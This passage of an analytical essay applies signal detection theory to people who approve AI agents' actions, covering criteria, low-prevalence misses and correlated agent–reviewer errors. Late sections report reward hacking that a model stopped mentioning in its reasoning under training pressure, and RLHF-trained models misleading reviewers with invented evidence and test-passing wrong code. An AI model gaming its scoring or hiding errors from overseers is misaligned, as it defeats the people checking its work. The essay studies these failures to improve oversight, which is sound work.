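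On the small invoices, a reviewer using the best possible criterion approves about 98% of payments, including 60% of the bad ones. With so little at stake, this is the right way to use a *d′* of 1.9, though an auditor might take it for carelessness. Even with this criterion, the reviewer's judgement is worth at most 49 cents a payment, less than the dollar each review costs.

### Whose costs count

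The formula gives the best criterion for the company, but reviewers respond to the costs that fall on them. Suppose a skilled reviewer hears about every late payment, and so feels the full $20 cost of a delay, but expects to bear only 2% of the loss from a fake invoice. The reviewer then treats a $10,000 loss like a $200 one and applies a cut-off of 2.16 to large invoices, as if they were small. With that cut-off, the check is worth about $38 a payment, slightly less than the $39 from deciding by coin toss.

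People who approve agents' actions are likely to be in this situation. A developer who rejects a sound command waits for the agent to find another way, while the harm from approving a bad one may fall on customers or another team. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and they note that the perceived consequences of errors and interventions also affect an overseer's judgement. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) describes a similar situation in banks, where employees decide whether a transaction flagged by software is fraud. Fear of losing their professional standing or their supervisor's trust influences these decisions, and the consequences of a wrong call may make them less willing to act on an alert.

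Companies could tell reviewers what *L* and *B* are, but professionals often resist putting numbers on such values. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever said how many harmless people a hospital should detain to avoid discharging one violent patient, though any cut-off implies an answer. They also cite a survey of medical directors at AIDS testing centres, in which 25% would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient whose chance of infection was above 15%, while half would wait until it was at least 95%. An organisation that leaves the criterion to each reviewer should expect differences of this size.

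### From alarms to AI

Researchers applied the theory to people supervising machines long before AI agents existed. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) studied operators in cockpits, power plants and automated factories who check a process after an automatic alarm sounds. They modelled the alarm and the operator as two detectors receiving noisy, partly correlated information. Designers usually choose the cut-off that gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this cut-off is not the best for the alarm and operator together, because the operator's strategy and workload respond to how often the alarm sounds. An AI agent that decides when to ask for approval has the same role as the alarm.

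Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, conclude from Sorkin and Woods's work that an alarm and a person may outperform the person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. Their own results complicate this conclusion. Student pilots performed a simulated flying task while watching for other aircraft with the help of an imperfect alert. When the alert produced four false alarms per miss instead of one, the pilots complied with it less, but their accuracy and flying improved. The pilots could check the traffic display themselves, whereas an approval prompt with little information gives a reviewer nothing comparable to check.

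A warning should also change the operator's criterion. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) replace *p* in the formula for β\* with the chance that a case is bad given what the system reported. If one in ten flagged small invoices is bad, β\* for them falls from 9.9 to 0.9, and much weaker evidence should be enough to reject one. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people move their criterion in the right direction after a warning, but not far enough.

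Douer and Meyer also measured how much a person contributes when a machine has already given its verdict. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines the person's responsibility as the share of uncertainty about their decision that remains once an observer knows the machine's output. Suppose a classifier marks half of all cases as bad. A reviewer who follows it 90% of the time, whether it marks a case good or bad, has a responsibility of 47%, and one who follows it 99% of the time has about 8%. Douer and Meyer applied the model to autonomous weapons and found that the person's responsibility is often low even when they have major functions, so a policy of keeping a human in the loop does little to guarantee that the human contributes much.

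In two laboratory experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with what participants did and with how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had help from a much better system. They relied on the system too little and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. High responsibility therefore doesn't show that a check is valuable, since someone who ignores the system and tosses a coin has a responsibility of 100%.

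Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to AI oversight in general. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and that researchers should study separately what affects an overseer's sensitivity and what affects the tendency to report an error. The distinction is useful because a remedy can change one without changing the other. Clearer information about an action may raise *d′*, whereas a stern instruction to be careful may only change *k*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI overseers and hypothesizes that longer records of an agent's work make them readier to reject.

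### A shift that accuracy does not reveal

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how an AI system's design can shift people's criterion while hardly changing their overall performance. In the experiment, 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words that included deliberately misleading ones. Some worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, an approach Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven.

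The groups differed significantly in their criterion, but not in accuracy or *d′*. People who saw a bare recommendation needed 0.19 standard deviations less evidence to confirm a theme than people working alone, and those who also saw an explanation needed 0.34 less. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion was close to that of people working alone, but this group took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the group that saw a bare recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher *d′*, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion.

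If an agent's recommendation to approve raised the invoice reviewer's cut-off by 0.34, the catch rate would fall from 60% to 47%, and the check on large invoices would be worth $45 instead of $58. We are assuming that a recommendation would raise the cut-off, since people in the experiment became readier to say that a theme was there and weren't deciding whether to let an action run. Each participant also completed only 10 puzzles with feedback and 10 without, so individual estimates of *d′* are rough and a modest difference between groups could have gone unnoticed. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but they tested lay people with varying knowledge of word puzzles, which is weak evidence about accountants or engineers.

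### Limits of the two curves

The figures for the invoice reviewer are based on the assumption that both curves have the same spread. According to the encyclopedia, measured ROC curves often depart from this assumption. Fake invoices may vary more than real ones, since some are crude and others nearly flawless. Suppose the evidence from bad payments is twice as spread out as the evidence from sound ones. A reviewer could still have an *h* of 60% and an *f* of 5%, but lowering the cut-off to 0.10 would raise the catch rate only to 85%, and the check would be worth $75 instead of $86. No cut-off would then make review cheaper than blocking every large payment. A company therefore needs more than one pair of error rates to decide whether to review or block.

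Swets and colleagues recommend getting more points on the curve by asking people how confident they are, for example on a five-step scale, and treating each step as a separate cut-off. The area under the resulting curve measures skill without assuming equal spreads. It is the chance that the reviewer, shown one bad case and one sound one, would pick out the bad one. For a *d′* of 1.9 with equal spreads, it is 91%. A prompt that accepts only "Yes" or "No" records a single point, and even estimating that point takes many bad cases. If a reviewer catches all 25 bad payments in a test, *d′* has no finite value, and the encyclopedia suggests entering a catch rate of 98% rather than 100%. At a base rate of 1%, collecting 25 bad payments would take about 2,500 real payments.

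The theory also divides cases into two kinds, although harm comes in degrees. Parasuraman and colleagues use the example of air traffic control, where their rules define a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. A controller may reasonably act when two planes are 8 miles apart in busy airspace, and leave a pair 6 miles apart alone in calm conditions. Strict scoring would count the first decision as a false alarm. Parasuraman and colleagues propose rating how much an event counts as a signal on a scale from 0 to 1, and scoring hits and false alarms by degree as well. Someone then has to choose how to convert distances into these values, which can look arbitrary.

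Losses on payments are already measured in dollars, but using the average loss can still misstate what review is worth. Suppose half of the bad large payments lose $19,000 each and the other half $1,000, so that *L* is still $10,000. If the reviewer catches 80% of the $19,000 losses and 40% of the $1,000 losses, *h* is still 60%, but review prevents $78 of expected loss per payment instead of $60. If the rates are swapped, it prevents only $42. A company should therefore weight its reviewers' misses by what they cost.

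People may also disagree about what counts as bad. Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well overseers detect unfair decisions requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refund requests are bad under a company's policy, and a reviewer rejects exactly those 100. An outside auditor with a different view of fair treatment agrees with 50 of the rejections, but thinks the other 50 requests should have been approved and 50 of the approved ones rejected. The reviewer and the auditor agree on 99% of the requests, yet the reviewer's catch rate is only 50% by the auditor's standard.

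## Why reviewers miss errors that are rare

People tend to catch a smaller share of bad cases as those cases become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. So far we have assumed that the invoice reviewer catches the same share of bad payments however rare they are. Most of the evidence for the effect comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects and report whether it is there.

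Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). In the terms used here, *h* fell from 93% to 70% because *p* fell.

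Detection can get much worse when errors are extremely rare. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These are frequencies of particular items, so an overall base rate can hide how rare some types of error are. A reviewer who often sees fake invoices may still miss a type of fraud that turns up once a year.

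Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read a set of 100 breast X-ray cases, half of them with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also mixed the same cases into the hospital's normal screening work over many months. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the normal workflow, more than double the share they missed in the half-and-half set, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. Wolfe suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of the misses in screening, though reading a test set also differs from ordinary clinical work in other ways.

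### What changes as targets become rare

When people miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms, it suggests that their criterion has changed. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* by pooling 62 effects from 29 publications. Each effect was the difference between a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials and one with targets in 40–60%. People needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare (*g* = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Sensitivity showed no reliable change (*g* = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

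The statistic *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations of the participants' scores, so −1.80 does not mean that the cut-off *k* rose by 1.8. An experiment by Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, gives a better idea of the movement in *k*. Participants looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food:

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | *d′* | Cut-off *k* |
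|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 2.46 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 2.85 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 3.24 |

The last two columns come from applying the equal-spread formulas to the average error rates. Although misses tripled, people could tell the two kinds of display apart equally well throughout.

The shift in the pooled studies was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and when the gap in prevalence between the two conditions was wider. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. These comparisons are less secure than the main result because Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such tests and found two significant effects, when about one would be expected by chance. Experiments that varied feedback directly are better evidence that it matters.

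The size of the main effect is also uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which could mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation, and they doubt that unpublished results would overturn the finding. They could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects, because the other publications did not report enough data. The direction of the shift seems reliable, but *g* = −1.80 may well overstate its size, especially for work in which people rarely learn whether they were right.

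### Why people miss rare targets

A stricter criterion explains much of the pattern, and the criterion can shift even when the images stay the same. Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for cancers in X-rays, 4% of which contained one. Some participants were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. Those participants then missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and *d′* did not change significantly.

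People also search for less time before reporting that there is no target when targets are rare, as Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. They proposed that rarity changes both how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target and when the person stops looking. A reviewer who stops halfway through a long command can miss an obvious problem on the last line.

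Differences between people fit this account. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students searched for a T among 24 shapes, with a target in 10% of displays. Students who spent longer on displays without a target did much better (a correlation of 0.79). But Kunar and colleagues list earlier experiments in which deliberately slowing people down did little to reduce misses. Making people wait before answering evidently does not make them use the time to search.

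Habit may also cause some misses. After hundreds of "no target" answers, a person may press that key before they can act on what they have just seen. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 participants correct their previous answer. After corrections, these participants missed 4% of targets at 50% prevalence and 10% at both 10% and 2% prevalence, and the effect of prevalence was no longer significant. However, Peltier and Becker report that they and other researchers failed to replicate this result. A correction also comes too late if the approved action has already deleted a database.

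Another explanation is mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, prevalence added little to a model that already included mind wandering.

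Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity makes minds wander, which causes misses, but that it probably also has some direct effect. This is more cautious than their title suggests, but may still be too strong, because nobody controlled when participants' minds wandered. The low-prevalence group also clearly reported more wandering only on displays that contained a target. Participants could not know in advance which displays those were, so finding or missing the target may have influenced their answers. Misses and false alarms both rose with mind wandering, which suggests a loss of sensitivity that the pooled studies did not reliably find. However, Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and attention may matter more when feedback is not raising the criterion.

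### When people see more of what is rare

Rarity can also make people see what they are looking for where it isn't present. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that when blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocuous requests unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it.

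Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had people judge whether dots were blue, first with blue dots on half of the trials and then on 10%. Each person did the task both with and without feedback after every answer. When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more if they weren't.

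Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady, but that feedback changes the information they use to do so. People without feedback notice only that they are answering "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and start answering "blue" more readily, whereas those with feedback see that most of their remaining errors are false alarms and become stricter. With feedback, people sometimes rejected even the clearest blues, so the low-prevalence effect is not confined to borderline cases.

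*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found a similar split in visual search. When target prevalence was 20% instead of 80%, the 106 people who received feedback missed more targets. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms. Feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found more misses when targets were rare. But they told participants before each set of trials how common targets would be, which may have had the same effect as feedback.

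Reviewers get uneven feedback on their decisions. When they approve a sound action, the work continues without trouble, so they regularly see signs that they were right. If they reject a sound action, the delay may show them their mistake. A bad action they approve may do no visible harm for weeks. This imbalance probably leads them to approve more. But a reviewer who never hears about the results, such as someone in a separate compliance team, might instead start rejecting harmless requests as the agent improves.

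### What a safer agent does to the value of the check

Suppose a better agent cuts the share of bad payments from 1% to 0.1%. If the invoice reviewer still caught 60% of bad payments and wrongly rejected 5% of sound ones, the check on a large invoice would be worth $4 instead of $58. The prevented loss, *phL*, falls from $60 to $6, while reviewing and wrong rejections still cost about $2.

The reviewer's cut-off would probably change as well. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, *k* rose by about 0.47 for each tenfold fall in the odds of a target. The 2005 results imply almost the same figure if *d′* stayed constant. The same shift in the invoice reviewer's cut-off would reduce *h* to 41% and *f* to 1.7%. A tenfold fall in *p* would therefore cut the prevented loss more than fourteenfold, to $4.14. The check would be worth $2.80, about a twentieth of its original value.

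The table compares this shift with no shift and with an equal shift in the opposite direction, which might happen without feedback. The base rate is 0.1% in all three cases.

| Reviewer's cut-off | *h* | *f* | Value, large invoices | Value, small invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 1.17 | 77% | 12% | $4.25 | −$3.24 |
| Stays at 1.64 | 60% | 5% | $4.00 | −$1.88 |
| Rises to 2.11 | 41% | 1.7% | $2.80 | −$1.26 |

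The safer agent still cuts the company's expected cost per large payment, including review, from $41.99 to about $7.20. But a manager who assumes the reviewer still catches the same share of errors would overestimate how much the review contributes.

When bad cases become rarer and the costs of errors stay the same, β\* rises and a reviewer should demand more evidence, so raising the cut-off is not necessarily a mistake. By this formula, *k* should have risen by 1.04 for Fleck and Mitroff's participants as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, but it rose by only 0.78.

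Searching less for rare things is also often sensible. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives the example of lions, which people in Minneapolis or Munich shouldn't spend much effort looking for. Searching less is dangerous at an airport checkpoint, though, because a missed bomb can kill people.

The invoice reviewer's cut-off was already far too high for large invoices, and raising it further makes the check worse. On small invoices, the same shift saves 62 cents a payment by preventing wrong rejections. At a base rate of 0.1%, the shift costs the company money only if a bad payment loses more than about $3,500. Many of the agent actions for which companies most want human approval, such as deleting a production database, are rare and would lose well over that amount if done wrongly.

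### From X-rays to commands

Participants in the pooled studies looked at medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters. None of them had to read code or shell commands, so applying the results to people who review agent actions takes some guesswork.

Pace is one reason for doubt. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered 1,400 trials, averaging under three seconds each, whereas radiologists typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff argued that rapid responding was therefore unlikely to explain radiologists' misses, and cited a study that had found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. The mammography results of Evans and colleagues weaken that conclusion. A developer who answers permission prompts at a glance works at a pace closer to that of the laboratory participants, while one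 reading a long code change works at a pace closer to a radiologist's.

A reviewer has to search a long code change for errors, and can miss one by stopping early. A two-word command has almost nothing to search, so reviewing it is closer to judging whether a request is ethical. Levari and colleagues found that people making that kind of judgement became stricter as unethical requests became rarer. If reviewers of commands did the same, they would wrongly reject more of an agent's work. However, the study's participants could judge each request from what they saw, while a command alone may not show what makes it dangerous.

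Bad agent actions may also be rarer than the targets in these experiments. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2–5% of trials, and none went below 1%. If an agent proposes one bad action in 10,000, the Airport Scanner results suggest that the catch rate could be much lower than in most of these experiments. But a developer approving a command on a live database has far more reason to look carefully than a player who loses very little by missing a virtual weapon.

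## When reviewer and agent miss the same errors

Researchers in the visual search experiments chose which displays contained a target, but nobody chooses where an agent makes errors. The value of a reviewer's check depends on the share of the agent's actual errors that the reviewer catches. A test that plants errors in other places can give a very different catch rate.

### Errors, misses and covariance

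Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the agent errs on case *x*, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses an error there. The chance that the agent errs on that case and the error gets past the reviewer is *a*(*x*)*m*(*x*). Averaging over all the cases the agent handles, which E[ ] denotes, gives

P(error escapes) = E[*am*] = E[*a*]E[*m*] + Cov(*a*, *m*)

The last term is the covariance, which is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if the reviewer is more likely to miss errors on the cases where the agent is more likely to make them, and negative if the reviewer is less likely to miss errors on those cases.

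Since E[*a*] is the base rate *p*, the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer misses is

1 − *h* = E[*m*] + Cov(*a*, *m*)/*p*

A company that assumes the errors are unrelated will use E[*m*] alone and overestimate the value of checking each action by *L* times the covariance. The overestimate is the same whether unreviewed actions would run or be blocked, because both cases include the same loss from wrongly approved actions, *p*(1 − *h*)*L*.

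Suppose half of an agent's payments are easy and half are hard. The agent errs on 1% of the easy payments and 9% of the hard ones. The reviewer misses 10% of the errors on easy payments and 70% of those on hard ones. In 1,000 payments, the agent makes on average 5 errors on easy payments, of which the reviewer misses 0.5, and 45 on hard payments, of which the reviewer misses 31.5. The reviewer therefore misses 32 of the agent's 50 errors, or 64%.

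If a manager tested this reviewer with equal numbers of planted errors in easy and hard payments, the reviewer would miss 40% of them. The manager would report a catch rate of 60%, but the true rate is 36%. If each bad payment loses the company $10,000 (*L*), the company would expect the reviewer to prevent an average loss of $300 per payment, but the reviewer prevents only $180. The $120 difference is the covariance, 0.012, times *L*.

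When losses are smaller, the mistake can make review look worthwhile even though it costs more than it saves. If a review costs $1 and the reviewer wrongly holds up 5% of sound payments at $20 each, a catch rate of 60% would justify review whenever a bad payment loses more than $65, but at the true rate of 36% the loss has to exceed $108.

The three reviewers in this table all check the same agent's work. Each misses 40% of the planted errors, so the manager's test cannot distinguish between them.

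| Misses on easy / hard payments | Covariance | Errors escaping per 1,000 payments | True catch rate | Loss prevented per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 70% | +0.012 | 32 | 36% | $180 |
| 40% / 40% | 0 | 20 | 60% | $300 |
| 70% / 10% | −0.012 | 8 | 84% | $420 |

### Programs that fail together

The formula comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

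*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why separately written programs usually don't fail independently, even if the programmers never communicate. Let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)², so across all inputs they fail together with probability E[θ²]. If failures were independent, the probability would be (E[θ])², which is smaller by the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. If half the inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 1%, and half are hard, with a rate of 9%, two programs would fail together on 0.41% of inputs instead of 0.25%.

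Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) explain in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that if one program fails on an input, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

A variance cannot be negative, so on average programs from a single population never do better than independent ones. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. This version fits an agent and a human reviewer better because they process a case in different ways. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the formula for a person and a machine looking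 for cancers in the same breast X-rays.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further tests, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests.

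A program with a good overall record can still be a poor check on another program. In the experiment, one program failed on 323 tests and another on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have failed on the same test, but the second program failed on all 323 tests that the first one failed. A company might well have picked the second program to check the first because it was right more than 99.9% of the time, yet it would have been wrong every time the first program was. Comparing the two outputs could still have revealed a problem if the wrong answers differed.

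About half of the faults in the experiment occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. Experience did not obviously prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with other programs.

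The experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. A person reviewing an agent also differs from the agent more than two computer science students differ from each other. But the experiment does show that keeping two judges apart is not enough to make their errors independent.

### Why the errors overlap

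Some cases are hard for almost anyone. When a fake invoice copies a real supplier's layout and order number, an agent has little reason to suspect it, and an accountant who looks at the same document doesn't have much more.

The agent and the reviewer may also lack the same fact. If the agent has not read the configuration file and the approval prompt shows only the command, neither can tell that a database reset will affect the live system. The reviewer cannot distinguish such bad requests from sound ones (*d′* is zero), so a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of sound requests will miss about 95% of these bad ones. Greater care helps only if it leads the reviewer to open the file.

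Even when a reviewer has the facts, the agent's account may influence how they interpret them. Strigini and colleagues studied a tool that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Looking at the X-ray and the marks together is faster than examining the X-ray alone first, but the marks may bias the reader, for instance by drawing attention away from areas the tool has missed. Strigini and colleagues therefore used separate miss rates for the reader depending on whether the tool had succeeded or failed.

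Approval prompts nearly always show the agent's proposal first, often with an explanation. An agent that has misread an invoice will repeat the mistake when it describes the invoice, so the reviewer's *m*(*x*) is probably higher for the agent's own errors than for errors a manager plants in the same payments without a plausible explanation. Controlled studies of how often people miss AI errors are a better guide to this effect than such planted errors.

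### What filters leave behind

Many agents check their own work, and companies add automatic filters before a request reaches a person. These checks usually remove the errors that are easiest to recognise. Suppose a filter removes every error on the easy payments in the example. The agent's errors fall from 50 to 45 per 1,000 payments, but the number the reviewer misses falls only from 32 to 31.5, because the reviewer was already catching nearly all the easy ones. The reviewer's catch rate on the remaining errors drops from 36% to 30%, although the reviewer has not changed. If the filter removed five errors on hard payments instead, the reviewer would miss 3.5 fewer errors.

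Knight and Leveson suggested something similar as one explanation for their results. Compilers and tests may catch faults unique to one program but miss those that come from common misconceptions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses this trade-off, in which testing makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs' remaining failures more alike.

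Training can remove the visible signs of an error without removing the error. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of reward hacking, in which a model exploits how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer reading that reasoning would have seen fewer warnings as the problem grew. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures illustrate how this can happen but do not measure how common it is in agents that people use.

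### Training on human approval

If training on tired reviewers' approvals produces more convincing errors, as in Mitchell and colleagues' feedback loop, it would raise *m*(*x*) directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such an effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. Asking people to rate every output is expensive, so developers usually use a substitute, often a reward model trained to imitate human ratings.

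Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then asked people to judge the output from before and after training, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The models' accuracy barely improved, but people approved more of their wrong output:

| Task and stand-in for human judgement | False-approval rate before training | After training |
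|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a shift towards harder questions.

Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented evidence that people found more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test that a reviewer wrote. The training had rewarded passing two simple tests because reviewers in a pilot study had checked programs in roughly that way. Reviewers made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even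 though they spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds on average instead of 540.

Later work cast doubt on how far ordinary training was responsible. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right, and the model being trained could not learn which answers were right. This is an unusually clear case of a model and its checker lacking the same information.

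Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment that used general preferences, with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or other details as well as on the missing text.

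They did not repeat the human evaluations, the other story experiment or the programming experiment, where the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people. The figures from Wen and colleagues are still evidence of how much worse reviewers can do when training rewards plausible answers and cannot detect whether they are true, but they are weak evidence that a well-run training process would have an effect of that size.

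### When people and machines fail on different cases

A negative covariance can occur in practice. Littlewood and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Some read the code and others ran tests. In one program, 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the code readers missed. The covariance for that program was −0.038, so a reader and a tester working separately would both miss 18% of the faults, compared with 22% if their misses were unrelated. The covariance for the other program was slightly positive, at +0.004.

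The kind of fault explained much of the difference. Code readers missed 70% of the faults in code describing trains' routes over sections of track, while testers missed only 29%. For the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. Both groups were students looking for planted faults, so this is evidence about methods of checking, not about a person reviewing an agent.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) reports encouraging but less dramatic results for people and machines. In the study, 145 people and five neural networks classified distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. For some pictures, all six people who saw them were right and confident, while at most one network was right. For others, most of the networks were right and nearly all the people were wrong.

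Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlation between two judges' confidence after accounting for the right answer. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network were therefore more independent than two people or two networks, but their correlation was still positive, so the experiment does not show people failing mainly on pictures that machines find easy.

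Combining a person with a network often gave better results than combining two people or two networks, but only when the accuracy of the person and the network fell within a fairly narrow range of each other. A much weaker partner added too little, even though its errors were different. By this reasoning, human review should become harder to justify only on the grounds that reviewers make different errors as agents become more accurate than their reviewers at a task.

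An approval step also lacks some of this experiment's advantages. The people classified each photograph without seeing the network's answer, and a statistical model then combined the two judgements according to how confident each was. A reviewer normally sees the agent's answer first and has to combine it with their own judgement unaided. The networks were also image classifiers, whereas language models learn from what people write and often from what people approve. Language models may therefore share more of our misconceptions, so we should not assume that a correlation of 0.4 applies to them. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same statistical method to people and language models, and estimates the correlation from data instead of assuming it.

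### Which case a company is in

The sign of the covariance depends largely on whether the reviewer has evidence that the agent lacked or misread. An accountant who rereads the invoice the agent read will tend to be fooled by the same good forgeries. If the accountant phones the supplier about a changed bank account, a perfect forgery is no harder to catch than a crude one. The same person's covariance with the agent can therefore be positive under one procedure and near zero, or even negative, under another.

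To find out, a company needs to know where both its agent and its reviewers make mistakes. The most direct way is to investigate a batch of past actions thoroughly, including the approved ones, and count how many of the agent's errors the reviewer caught. With the agent in the example, 1,000 payments would contain about 50 errors. A measured catch rate of 36% would then have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, small enough to rule out the 60% from the manager's test. If the agent erred on only 1% of payments, the company would need to investigate about 5,000 to find the same number of errors.

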